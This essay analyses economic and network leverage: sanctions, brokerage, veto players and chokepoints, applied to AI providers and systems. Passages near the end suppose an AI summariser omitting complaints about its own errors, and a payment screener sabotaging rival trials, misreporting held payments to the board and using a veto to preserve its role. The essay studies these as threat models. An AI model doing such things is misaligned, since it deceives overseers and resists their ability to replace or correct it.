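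### Why the last few per cent matter most

Clayton and colleagues estimate power from what countries spend and where they spend it. They use a standard formula, known as CES for "constant elasticity of substitution", for how much the cost of an input rises when a buyer loses a supplier:

cost multiplier = (1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here ω is the lost supplier's share of what the buyer spent on the input. The elasticity σ is higher when the buyer can more easily replace one supplier's product with another's. The table shows the result for σ = 5 and σ = 1.78, the value Clayton and colleagues use for financial services.

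| Lost supplier's share | Cost multiplier at σ = 5 | Cost multiplier at σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 11 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 47 |

At an elasticity of 5, raising one supplier's share of an input from 85% to 95% adds more to the buyer's costs than raising it from 50% to 85%. A buyer at 85% gets 15% of the input from other suppliers, three times the 5% that a buyer at 95% gets from them.

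The full measure also depends on how much a country spends on each sector and how much of that goes abroad. In its simpler form, it is

power = β/(1 − β) × the sum over sectors of S × 1/(1 − h) × ln[1 − F + F(1 − ω)^((h − 1)/(σ − 1))]

The two sectors are finance and everything else. S is the sector's share of the country's spending, F is the share of that spending going to foreign suppliers, and ω is the hegemon's share of the foreign part. Clayton and colleagues set h, the elasticity between home and foreign suppliers, to half of σ. They set β, which governs how quickly returns diminish as production grows, to 0.8. The result is roughly the share of profits that firms in the target country would lose.

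Their average country spends 5% of its budget on finance and 17% of that abroad, and the United States and its allies control 78% of the foreign part. The formula then gives a loss of about 7% of profits. For all other goods and services combined, where the allies' share is 54%, the loss is about 11%. Finance therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the allies' power, although it is only 5% of spending.

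The next table gives their estimates for 2019, as a percentage of profits, if the United States or China acted without allies.

| Target | US: finance | US: everything else | China: finance | China: everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 3.8 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| United Kingdom | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| South Korea | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
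| Vietnam | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6.7 |

China's power comes almost entirely from trade in goods, while finance is an important part of America's. These numbers are much smaller as shares of national income, because profits are only a fifth of income in the simplest version of the model. Mexico's total of 13.8% would then be less than 3% of its income. The finance estimates are also sensitive to the elasticity, and American financial power would shrink quickly if the elasticity were 3 or more. But the broad categories hide narrow chokepoints such as rare earths, so the estimates may understate China's power.

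Russia's case shows how much a small alternative can weaken a dominant supplier. After 2014, the allies' share of the foreign financial services Russia used may have fallen from about 93% to 84%, and Russia also spent less on them. Clayton and colleagues estimate that these changes roughly halved the allies' financial power over Russia, but much of the underlying data is estimated.

### What a market share says about AI

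Clayton and colleagues expect economies of scale to create more dependence of this kind, including on AI. But an AI company's share of the world market is a poor guide to its power over one customer, because ω in the formula is the supplier's share of what a particular buyer uses. A company with 10% of the market provides all of F's screening if F has no other screener.

The elasticity also depends on how long the buyer has to find a replacement. F can replace almost none of the screener's work on the day it loses it, but after a year it may have a rival product running just as well. The estimates for countries assume that buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases, so they leave out the first days and weeks, when a bank that can't make payments would be most willing to give in.

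Events in 2026 suggest that an AI provider's power over its customers varies widely by task. In the simulated break-in that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, the freely downloadable Kimi K3 did far worse than the strongest models, so anyone who needed the strongest models' level of skill would lose a lot by switching to Kimi K3. A fraud-screening company can't demand much of JPMorgan, which has its own model. When Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models in June, customers could still use less advanced models or switch to other companies. They regained both models within weeks, so the episode doesn't show what they would have conceded in a longer withdrawal.

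### Who collects the gain

The extra 15 goes to the company that bills F. If one company runs the screener and another supplies the model inside it, as in the FIS project with Anthropic, they also have to bargain with each other. Suppose the company running the screener could switch to an equally good model at a cost of 2. The model's developer could then gain only about 1 from that switching cost, while the company running the screener could still exploit the full 30 that F would have to spend to leave.

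A government with authority over the provider can use the same gap. When the screener costs 20, F would obey an order that cost it up to 50 rather than lose the service. When the price is 35, F would obey only if the order cost it 35 or less. Higher fees reduce what the government can demand by the same amount, so a government that wants influence abroad may prefer its companies to charge less. Clayton and colleagues similarly argue that China can gain power by subsidising exports, because cheap goods discourage other countries from building their own industries.

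The AI model gets none of the money, though switching costs might keep it in use for longer. If a rival offers a screener worth 20 more to F, F still won't spend 30 to switch. But the provider can replace the model inside its own product at any time, often without F having to change anything. F's switching costs therefore protect the provider's position much more than any version of the model. They would protect a particular version only if the banks had built their procedures around its behavior and objected to replacing it.

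### Contracts, second suppliers and in-house systems

A long contract at a fixed price is the simplest protection, and it works until something happens that the contract does not cover. If a new law required banks to screen a kind of payment that the contract did not mention, the provider could bargain over the added screening, much as Fisher did over the new plants.

Reputation can fill some of the gaps. If the provider squeezes an extra 15 out of F, and another bank that pays 20 leaves as a result, the provider loses money. Klein and colleagues argue that a supplier will keep its promises as long as its future business is worth more than what it could gain by breaking them. This restraint weakens near the end of a relationship, because a provider that is about to go bankrupt or abandon the product has little future business to protect.

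Providers also have a reason to demand less than they could. In the basic version of Clayton and colleagues' model, countries that expect the hegemon to take everything it can stop using its services altogether. The hegemon does better by committing in advance to take less, for instance through an international organisation. An AI company might offer price guarantees for the same reason.

Customers can also reduce the cost of switching suppliers. American businessmen told Coase in 1932 that a customer could buy the specialised equipment its supplier needed and keep it in the supplier's factory. General Motors owned the tools and dies that Fisher used to make its car bodies. F could likewise insist on owning the records of past fraud cases, the screener's settings and the tests used to check results. If that cut the cost of switching from 30 to 15, the provider's share would fall from 35 to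 27.5.

A second screener, already connected and ready to take over, would bring F's alternative back up to 60 and the provider's share back down to 20. That would save F 15, so the second screener is worth having if it costs less than that. F would spend this money only because it can't trust the provider, and Klein and colleagues count such standby arrangements as a real cost of hold-up.

Clayton and colleagues argue that an alternative with as little as 10% of the market can protect a medium-sized economy from much of the pressure. Their calculation holds prices constant, so it assumes the target can buy more from the alternative without driving up the price. That may be wrong for AI in the short run, because a small rival may not have the computing power to take on all of F's payments at once.

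The bank could also do what General Motors did and bring the work in-house. That removes the outside supplier, but a hold-up can still happen. According to Brooks, Robert Freeland argues that the Fisher brothers held up General Motors only after the merger, as employees. In 1934 they threatened to leave together, and William du Pont called it "almost a hold up". A bank that builds its own screener may find that only a few engineers understand it, and that they know they can demand more because of it.

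Owning the screener would free F from the provider's fees. It would not by itself reduce any leverage the AI system itself had, because F would still need the system to release its payments. But F could inspect, change or replace the model without another company's permission.

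## When does a go-between gain power, and when is it bypassed?

A go-between connects people or organisations that do not deal with each other directly. Estate agents are go-betweens, and so are AI agents that shop or negotiate for someone. The payment screener's maker can withhold its own product, but a go-between mainly offers access to other parties. It may lose its fee once those parties can contact each other directly.

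### Structural holes

The sociologist Ronald Burt gave the standard account of this position in his 1992 book *Structural Holes*. A structural hole is a missing tie between two of a person's contacts. If a trader knows a farmer and a miller who have never met, the trader can buy from one and sell to the other at a mark-up. If the farmer and the miller start talking, the mark-up will probably shrink.

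Burt's measure, called constraint, is high when a person has few such gaps to exploit. The network software igraph calculates it for person i as

C = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + Σ_q pᵢ_q p_qⱼ)²

Here pᵢⱼ is the share of i's ties that go to contact j, and q stands for each of i's other contacts. The inner sum adds i's indirect ties to j, through other contacts who know j.

If a broker has four equally strong ties to people who do not know one another, each share is 0.25, and the four squared shares of 0.0625 add up to a constraint of 0.25. If all four contacts know one another, each of them also has four ties, one to the broker and three to the other contacts. The inner sum is then 3 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.19, which raises each contact's total to about 0.44. Squaring the four totals and adding them gives a constraint of about 0.77.

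Researchers have linked low constraint to promotion, pay, patents and other kinds of success. But *Reassessing Constraint's Meaning*, which simulates more than 80,000 networks, finds that the measure mostly reflects how many contacts people have and how evenly they divide their ties. Whether the contacts know each other makes little difference. For example, someone who is the only link between two strangers has a constraint of 0.5. A member of a group of nine who all know one another has a lower constraint, 0.44, despite having no gap to bridge.

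Constraint also doesn't account for rival brokers. In the network of six banks, the screener's constraint is about 0.24. If a second screener connects to all six banks, the first one's constraint falls to 0.21, as if its position had improved. The formula covers only ties among the screener's own contacts, and the rival is not one of them. Betweenness does account for the rival, and the first screener's score falls by half. Burt (2015) describes betweenness as a count of the structural holes to which a person has exclusive access. For a go-between that wants to charge a fee, exclusive access probably matters more than the number of holes.

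### Keeping parties apart or bringing them together

Some brokers profit by keeping their contacts apart. The sociologist Georg Simmel called such a broker the *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices. Other brokers introduce their contacts to each other, a role the sociologist David Obstfeld named the *tertius iungens*, the third who joins.

The Medici of Florence are the classic case of a family that gained power because other families were poorly connected to each other. *Centrality*, a course text, uses the network of the city's leading families as an example, and in it even the Albizzi, the Medici's great rivals, reach the Barbadori through the Medici. John Padgett and Christopher Ansell explained the family's rise in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici* (1993). The Medici married into old families, mostly from other parts of the city, and did business with newer families from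 their own district. These two groups of supporters had few ties to each other and little liking for each other, so they could act together only through the Medici.

The rival families had intermarried much more densely, which gave them many possible leaders and no clear one. They exiled Cosimo de' Medici in 1433, but when the Albizzi tried to raise armed men the next year, several allies hesitated. Cosimo returned and dominated the city. Padgett and Ansell argue that he had not planned this network. The case doesn't isolate the effect of network position, because the Medici also had a very profitable bank.

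A broker who introduces all four contacts to one another gives up the gaps between them, and the broker's constraint rises from 0.25 to 0.77. Brokers still make introductions because some projects need everyone to work together, because the people they introduce may return the favour, and because introductions are sometimes the service they sell, as with matchmakers.

### Why the middle can be weak

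Separation did not help the most central person in an experiment by Karen Cook, Richard Emerson and colleagues (1983). Five people formed a line, 1–2–3–4–5, and neighbours could negotiate over how to split 24 points. Person 3 is the most central by the usual measures and lies between four pairs of other people, while persons 2 and 4 each lie between three.

*Power and Centrality in Social Exchange* (Park and Vasilescu, 2024) describes an experiment in which 100 university students played 27 rounds and could each make only one deal per round. Players knew about their own possible partners but not the rest of the network. They also had some poorer options, worth 8 points per deal.

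Bonacich (1987) reports in *Power and Centrality* that the people next to the middle person did best. They averaged 15.43 of the 24 points in deals with someone at an end and 13.97 in deals with the middle person, who therefore kept about 10 points per deal.

The one-deal limit explains this. Every 24-point deal includes person 2 or person 4, so a round can have only two. Persons 1, 3 and 5 compete for these deals, and one of them always goes without. If person 3 asks for too much, person 2 can deal with person 1, who has no other good partner. Person 3 can turn to person 4, but person 4 can deal with person 5 instead.

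In theory, persons 2 and 4 could have pushed the others down to 4 points, half of an 8-point deal. The others never fell that low, and persons 2 and 4 showed a clear advantage only in the last nine rounds. Players who could not see the whole network may have had to learn how strong they were from refusals.

Bonacich proposed a measure that can handle both this case and ordinary communication. Each person's score c depends on the scores of that person's contacts:

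cᵢ = Σⱼ (α + βcⱼ)Rᵢⱼ

R is 1 if two people have a tie and 0 otherwise, α sets the scale, and β determines whether well-connected contacts help or hurt. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the middle of the line scores 6.9, its neighbours 6.2 and the ends 3.5. With β = −0.4, the middle scores 0.8, less than its neighbours at 1.5 but more than the ends at 0.4.

A positive β suits gossip, because a contact who hears from many people has more to pass on. When a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another, as in some kinds of bargaining, a negative β fits better. A shopping agent usually works in this second kind of network, because a customer who needs one sofa will buy it from one shop. The payment screener does not, since a bank that pays C can also pay D.

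### What go-betweens charge

In other markets, goods have to pass through intermediaries. Choi, Galeotti and Goyal studied such markets with 156 students in London in *Trading in Networks* (2014; journal version 2017). A good worth 100 tokens had to travel from a source to a destination. All the intermediaries named their prices at once, and the good took the cheapest route if the total price was no more than 100. Intermediaries on that route received their prices, and the rest got nothing. Each session had 60 rounds, with new positions every round.

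Some groups traded around a ring, which always gave them two routes. In others, six hubs formed a ring and each hub had two outer nodes attached. Anyone trading from an outer node had to go through its hub, which made the hub critical.

The theory left the outcome open. In every equilibrium with trade, the intermediaries together take either everything or nothing. They take everything if one of them is critical, but the theory doesn't settle how they divide it. The experiment gave a clearer answer. The last three rows of the table come from a later study, *Effect of network topology and node centrality on trading* (Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2020).

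| Network | Critical intermediaries | Average cost of cheapest route, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of 4 | None | About 5 |
| Rings of 6 and 10 | None | 10–20 |
| Ring with hubs, two routes | None | About 28 |
| Ring with hubs, two routes | One or two, plus others | 62–83 |
| Ring with hubs, one route | Two | About 96 |
| Ring with hubs, one route | One | 99 |
| Random network, 50 nodes | None | 6 |
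| Random network, 26 nodes | None | 28 |
| "Small-world" network, 26 nodes | None | 77 |

When critical intermediaries, the ones traders could not avoid, shared a route with non-critical ones, they took 67–80% of the fees by the last 20 rounds, although they never outnumbered the others. In one arrangement, the critical intermediary charged about 50. The only other intermediary on the short route charged about 24, and the three others on the long route charged about 8 each, so both routes cost about 74. Competition held down only the non-critical intermediaries' fees.

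In the larger rings, when one route was shorter, customers also took the longer one in about a third of trades. Abeltino and colleagues argue more generally that actors in a network may take longer routes if the shortest ones are blocked or exploitative.

Cardoso and colleagues placed 24 people in each 26-node network, with the source and destination as the other two nodes. Nobody was critical, but in the small-world network, where most ties are local, the cheapest route cost 77 on average. In almost a third of rounds it cost more than 100, so no trade took place. A player's location had no measurable effect on the price they asked. Players mostly raised their price after being on the winning route and lowered it after missing out.

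The high total fees were split among several intermediaries, so they do not show that any one person was powerful. On the cheapest route in the small-world network, each intermediary charged about 13 tokens, and roughly six of these charges add up to the 77. A sole critical intermediary in the earlier experiment got 99. Location may have mattered little for prices because no location was critical, but it did affect profits, since players on the shortest routes won business more often.

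The number of separate routes explains much of the rest. The team's preprint, *Trading in Complex Networks* (2019), adds the 50-node network, where people averaged four ties instead of three and fees were only 6. In its simulations, fees fell to zero once there were more than three routes that shared no intermediary. A customer with two long routes may therefore still pay a lot in total, even though it can avoid any particular intermediary.

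Long chains also make trades more likely to fail when intermediaries don't know how much a deal is worth. Choi and colleagues tested this at the University of Essex by drawing the value at random from 1 to 100 and having intermediaries set prices without knowing it. With one critical intermediary, 65% of trades went through, compared with only 25% when there were six in a row. Each of the six charged less, about 13 instead of 32, but their combined fees came to about 80. A purchase that passes through a shopping assistant, a price-comparison agent and a seller's agent could fail in the same way, even if each charges a modest fee.

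People can also avoid a go-between by creating their own links. In *Brokerage* (Choi, Goyal and Moisan, 2020), groups of 50 people paid to form links with each other. Under one rule, intermediaries earned a share of a trade only if every route between the traders passed through them. Most people then wanted two links, which were enough to place them on a loop and let them avoid paying anyone, and earnings were fairly equal. Under another rule, intermediaries on the shortest route earned a share even when a longer route existed. People then linked to a single hub, which could earn more than 12 times the median. So an alternative route protects customers only if it is good enough for them to use.

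### AI agents between buyers and sellers

An AI shopping agent stands between a customer and many shops, but the customer can usually visit those shops directly, and the shops can refuse to deal with the agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent could shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acted for customers who had given it permission.

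Amazon can turn such agents away because its customers already know where to find it. A small shop may not be able to. Suppose a shop makes $10 on each sale, and half the customers an agent sends would have come anyway. The shop should accept a commission of up to $5 per sale, since it would lose half of those sales by refusing. If 95% would have come anyway, the most it should pay is 50 cents. This limit doesn't depend on how much of the shop's business comes through the agent. An agent could handle most of a famous retailer's orders and still have little power over it, as long as customers would go directly to the retailer if the agent dropped it.

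That could change if people stop visiting shops themselves. Customers who have let an agent choose their groceries for five years may no longer know which shops their groceries come from or what things cost there. Fewer of them would go directly to a shop the agent had dropped, so the provider could raise its commission without improving its model.

A negotiating agent that works for both sides can learn a great deal. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a machine and the seller would accept 60. If both tell the agent their limits, it can work out that there is a gain of 40 to share, which neither side can work out alone. It could steer the price towards whichever side its provider favours, or the provider could set its fee close to 40. But if the two sides could find each other and agree on a price without the agent, using time and effort worth 6 in total, they should refuse any fee above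 6.

Direct contact between buyer and seller limits the fee a provider can charge, but the provider keeps the information it has learned. It may still know the seller's lowest price after the seller has left, and could use it the next time it represents one of the seller's customers. Businesses that realise this may hide their true limits from the agent, which would make it worse at finding deals. A provider can reassure them by running separate sessions for the two sides with no shared records, but then it gives up the advantage of being in the middle.

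### AI between models, and between staff and managers

Routing services such as OpenRouter connect an app to many AI models, and some choose a model for each request. Each request normally goes to one model, so developers whose models are about equally good have to compete for it, like the people at the ends of Cook's line. The router has less power over the apps, because their makers can buy from the model developers directly or use another router, as in the ring of four, where competition between two intermediaries drove the fee down to about 5%. A router might be able to charge more if it had learned from millions of requests which model handles each task best, because an app that left would lose the benefit of that knowledge.

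All these calculations assume that the go-between is trying to profit. In *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, Gao and Ventresca (2026) trained AI agents with different preferences in two games about shared resources. In one of their networks, four agents had ties only to a fifth in the centre. When the researchers rewarded every agent for its neighbours' gains as well as its own, the central agent's reward depended on four others. In a game where someone had to clean a water source so that apples could grow, it only cleaned. In the other game, its share of the apples works out at about 3%. When the researchers instead rewarded the outer agents for the central agent's gains, the central agent gathered the most apples and left the cleaning to others.

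The network in these games determined whom the agents cared about, not whom they could reach, so the result provides little evidence about bargaining. It does suggest that an AI's place in a network won't predict its behavior unless we also know its goals.

That matters most when the AI can gain influence without charging anyone. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to summarise employees' messages for managers and to explain the managers' decisions to employees. If the assistant tends to leave out complaints about its own mistakes, managers may keep it longer than they otherwise would. This can happen without the provider knowing or anyone agreeing to a demand.

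Such an assistant is easy to check if people make the effort. If it distorts one message in five and a manager reads ten randomly chosen originals each week, the chance of picking at least one distorted message is about 89% in the first week and 99% within two weeks. The manager still has to notice that the summary was wrong, which is easier after talking to the person who wrote the message.

People who distrust each other are less likely to have that conversation. Burt observes that separated groups can come to define themselves against each other and trade stereotypes about the other side. If staff and managers see each other this way, each may prefer to hear from the assistant, just as the Medici's two groups of supporters dealt with the Medici rather than with each other.

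## Is the power to stop things also the power to direct them?

A payment screener can hold a payment, and an assistant that writes summaries can leave out a complaint, but neither can order a bank to do anything. The power to prevent is the ability to stop an action or a flow, while the power to direct is the ability to bring about a chosen outcome, including by getting others to act. The sociologist James Coleman worked out how much these two powers can differ in a voting body.

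*Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968) gives each member of a voting body two scores. *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting* (Leech, 2002) sets out the formulas. You list every way the members could vote and count those that lead to action. Then you count the member's swings, the cases where changing that member's yes to a no would block the action.

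power to prevent = swings / outcomes that lead to action

power to initiate = swings / outcomes that do not

Five members can vote yes or no in 2⁵ = 32 ways. If all five must vote yes, only one of these leads to action, and any member could block it. Each member therefore has one swing, a power to prevent of 1/1 = 1, and a power to initiate of 1/31, or about 0.03. The table shows how the two scores change with the number of votes required.

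| Votes needed, out of 5 | Outcomes that lead to action, out of 32 | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |

The top row is like a fire alarm, which anyone can set off and hardly anyone can prevent.

Real vetoes can also leave their holders with little power to initiate change. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires 85% of the votes for some major decisions, and in 1999 the United States had about 17.5%, enough to block them on its own. Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, calculates that this rule gave the United States a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of about 0.00001. Under a simple majority, both would have been 0.76. John Maynard Keynes had warned in 1943 that a high threshold would limit the Americans' ability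 to make changes as much as it helped them block changes they disliked. The Americans insisted on it anyway because they did not trust the new institution.

These scores treat every combination of votes as equally likely, though in practice some are more likely than others. The IMF also rarely holds formal votes. Coleman himself cautioned that knowing the power a rule gives someone is not enough to predict behaviour.

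Coleman's power to initiate is weaker than a power to direct, because it counts cases in which others have already agreed and only one more yes is needed. Suppose a transfer from bank C to bank D needs the agreement of C, D and the screener. The screener's power to initiate is 1/7, but it can only let through a payment that C has already decided to make.

### A veto protects the existing state of affairs

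The political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. According to *Veto Players* (2013), a chapter on formal models of politics, policy should be more stable when there are many veto players who want different things. To predict which new policy they will choose, you also need to know who makes the proposals.

Suppose the banks send 4% of payments to human investigators, and any change needs the consent of both A and B. A would like 7% and B would like 5%. Each accepts any figure that is no further from its ideal than 4% is, so both would accept anything from 4% to 6%. If A makes the only proposal, it can ask for 6%, while B in the same position would propose 5%.

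If C, which wants 3%, is now given a veto, it will reject every increase. A and B will reject every cut, so the figure will stay at 4%. C can block any change but can't bring the figure down to 3%.

An AI system with a veto would be in C's position. It might be able to stop the banks from reducing its role, but not to make them expand it. A veto would be enough if the system only wanted to keep things as they were. To change them, it would have to offer to stop blocking in return for something.

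### Deterring and compelling

In June 1945, French troops occupied a province in northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked. The economist Thomas Schelling uses the case in *The Art of Commitment* to show how cutting off supplies can put pressure on someone without provoking a fight.

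Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps someone from starting something, from what he called compellence, which makes someone act. You can deter someone by setting up a threat and waiting, perhaps forever. Compellence needs a deadline, and you often have to start the punishment and keep it up until the other side gives in, so you must be able to bear it for that long too.

Compellence also needs a clear demand. "Do nothing" is easy to understand, but "go back" raises the question of how far. The target must believe the pressure will stop if it complies and that another demand won't follow. It must also prefer giving in to holding out, which is less likely when giving in is humiliating. A country deterred from invading can say it never meant to invade, but the Soviet Union could not pretend it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

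Truman's threat met these conditions unusually well. The French knew exactly which valley to leave, and the United States could resume deliveries as soon as they left. France also valued the territory much less than its army's supplies. Clayton and colleagues describe a similar success in the Suez crisis of 1956. The United States threatened to withdraw support for Britain's currency reserves while the pound was under attack, and Britain agreed to pull its troops out.

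A threat can be too destructive to be useful. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where the money is. The pirate's mate laughs, because the captive knows that a dead man can't tell them. A screener that stopped all of bank F's payments to win a longer contract would have a similar problem, since F would have to replace it at once to stay in business.

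Deterrence would be much easier for the payment screener than compellence. If it slowed F's payments whenever F tried a rival product, F's managers might stop running trials after three bad ones, and the delays would end. The screener would never have to state a demand, and the managers may think they have simply learned that switching is risky.

Compelling F to let it freeze whole accounts would be harder, because F could not tell from delayed payments what the screener wanted.

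### How often sanctions work

Economic sanctions provide the largest body of evidence on whether the power to withhold something can be used to direct what others do. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reviews a database of 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Governments use sanctions more than ever. *Understanding and improving sanctions today* (Sabatini and Isard, 2025) counts 596 in force at the end of 2023. The United States led 47% of them.

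In the best-known early study of economic sanctions, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott examined 115 cases from 1914 to 1990. They judged 40 successful and reported a success rate of 34%. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined those 40 and accepted only five as successes, or about 4% of all 115 cases.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
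|---|---|
| Force, used directly or indirectly, settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to determine | 3 |
| Success | 5 |

Pape counted only political concessions, excluded trade disputes, and did not credit sanctions with outcomes that force had settled. His figure may be the more relevant one for an AI system that can block payments but has no army, though a study of whether sanctions can help an army would count differently. Elliott disputed his findings, and the argument continued in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The third edition of the original study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, published in 2007, enlarged the set to 174 cases.

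Later estimates are mostly closer to the original figure than to Pape's. A 2023 survey by some of the researchers behind the large database put the average success rate at about a third. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) gives about 40%, but its measure of success is "some meaningful behavioral change", which can fall well short of what the sanctioning government asked for. Drezner's *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions* (2026) sums up the results from five major datasets as "statistical mediocrity".

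Sanctions can therefore cause economic pain without achieving their political goal. In 1990, economists tended to expect that sanctions would hurt Iraq enough to make it leave Kuwait within a year. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all scholars expected sanctions to seriously damage Russia's economy but not to make it leave, according to Felbermayr and colleagues.

Cutting off a target can also do unintended damage. Drezner notes that American measures threatened to bankrupt the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, an outcome the US government had neither expected nor wanted. Russia has used its gas pipelines to pressure its neighbours since the 1990s, with results he calls uneven at best.

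### The threats that nobody carries out

These success rates mostly describe sanctions that governments actually imposed, so they leave out threats that worked on their own.

One dataset does include threats. Veetil (2026), *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?*, reports that the dataset covers 1,412 episodes between 1945 and 2005, and that in 567 of them a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them. In some of those cases the target gave in, and in others the government backed down.

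Including threats could change the estimated success rate of sanctions a lot. Suppose a third of the 845 imposed sanctions succeeded, or about 282. The success rate for all episodes would then be about 20% if none of the 567 threats worked and 60% if all of them did. The true figure is somewhere in between, and we can't work out where from the rate for imposed sanctions alone.

The comparison is further complicated because governments may impose sanctions to satisfy voters or to punish, without much hope of a concession. Felbermayr and colleagues find that changing a specific policy was the declared aim in over 60% of cases in the 1950s but under 10% by the 2020s. The most common aim is now defending human rights, where it is harder to tell whether a target has complied.

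Banks may give in more readily than states. Pape argues that nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners, and that governments can find substitutes for lost goods or shift the burden onto their opponents. A bank's shareholders are unlikely to accept years of losses out of pride. Pape also does not deny that pressure can work in purely economic disputes, so an AI provider that only wants a higher fee might do better than these figures suggest.

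A demand that a bank stop inspecting the AI system would be more like a political demand. Regulators might forbid the bank to accept it, and the managers would have good reason to fear what came next. Since the system also can't bargain openly, it would probably succeed less often than the governments in these datasets, unless the bank depended on it far more than most countries depend on any one trading partner.

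### Choosing what others see

An AI system may not need to threaten anybody if people rely on it to tell them what their options are. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power has two faces: winning open disputes, and keeping issues that might hurt you from coming up for a decision. Clayton and colleagues connect the second to what Strange called structural power.

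Someone who controls an agenda can sometimes pick the winner without voting. Suppose three managers must choose among fraud screeners X, Y and Z by holding majority votes between two at a time.

| Manager | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose three managers are choosing between products X, Y and Z. X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. If the managers first vote between Y and Z, Y wins and then loses to X. If they start with X and Y, X wins and then loses to Z. An AI assistant that set the order of the votes could therefore decide which product the company bought, even though every manager voted freely and nobody received false information.

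This trick works only when each option would lose to one of the others. If X would beat both, it wins in any order. The assistant could still leave X off the shortlist, which works whatever the managers prefer, unless one of them has heard of X elsewhere.

### Experiments on AI and opinions

An assistant that drafts text can influence its users more directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Those whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that it is good.

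Some writers may have accepted the suggestions just to finish sooner. But a survey afterwards found that the assistants had also shifted the views people gave as their own.

Conversations can change minds about elections too, though usually not by much. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

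These numbers are hard to apply to a bank. Most people already have firm views on presidential candidates, while a manager choosing between two fraud screeners may have none and so might be easier to sway. But the manager can also consult colleagues, competing salespeople and the bank's own fraud losses. The experiments also tested systems that researchers had set up to favour one side, so they show what a biased assistant can do, but not how often assistants are biased.

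Shifting choices by a few percentage points on average gives nobody control over a particular decision, but an assistant that thousands of firms use could affect many close ones. Suppose 10,000 firms are choosing between two suppliers and would otherwise split evenly. If the assistant moves 4% of the firms from one supplier to the other, 400 firms switch and the split becomes 54 to 46. Each firm's managers would probably say they had made up their own minds, which would be true at most of the firms. If the firms used competing assistants that leaned in different directions, much of the effect would cancel out.

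### Using both powers together

A system that can both block events and describe them could influence decisions more than it could with either ability alone. Suppose a bank will soon decide whether to keep its payment screener. A burst of held payments could by itself make fraud seem to be rising. But the screener also writes the monthly report for the bank's board, and it describes those payments as attacks it stopped, so the directors renew the contract.

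The screener has got F to act without making a demand or a promise. It has also avoided humiliating the directors, because they don't know there was anything to resist. But they were already considering renewal. Persuading them to do something nobody at F had proposed, such as dismissing the fraud investigators, would take a much longer series of reports, and the investigators could expose the false ones by telephoning a few of the customers whose payments had stopped.

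A screener that can only hold or release payments has little chance of directing what people do. It could help keep its place by making trials of a rival go badly, but it cannot suggest a new course of action. An assistant that writes shortlists and briefings can do so without any power to block. How often its suggestions are followed depends on how many of its readers have another source of information.

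## How do dependent parties escape a chokepoint, and how fast?

A dependent party can escape a chokepoint in three main ways. Substitution means using another supplier for the same job, as when bank F replaces its payment screener with a rival product. Rerouting means reaching the same partner by another path, as banks A and B can do by paying each other over their direct line. Fragmentation means leaving the shared network for a separate one. If D, E and F set up their own system, they can pay each other freely, but paying A, B or C becomes harder.

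All of these take time, and a supplier's threat is worth more the longer they take.

### How long can the target hold out?

Suppose a target loses 1 unit a day without its supplier, and the supplier demands a one-off payment of 50 units. A target that can replace the supplier in 30 days loses 30 units by refusing, so it should refuse. If a replacement would take 80 days, paying is cheaper. The break-even point is 50 days, or 35 if the replacement itself costs 15 units.

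Losses are seldom this steady. A carmaker with 20 days' stock of magnets loses nothing at first, which moves its break-even point from 50 days to 70. If the replacement takes over the work at an even pace, the average daily loss is half a unit and the target can hold out for up to 100 days. Losses can also speed up. For example, a bank that can't make payments for two weeks may lose most of its customers.

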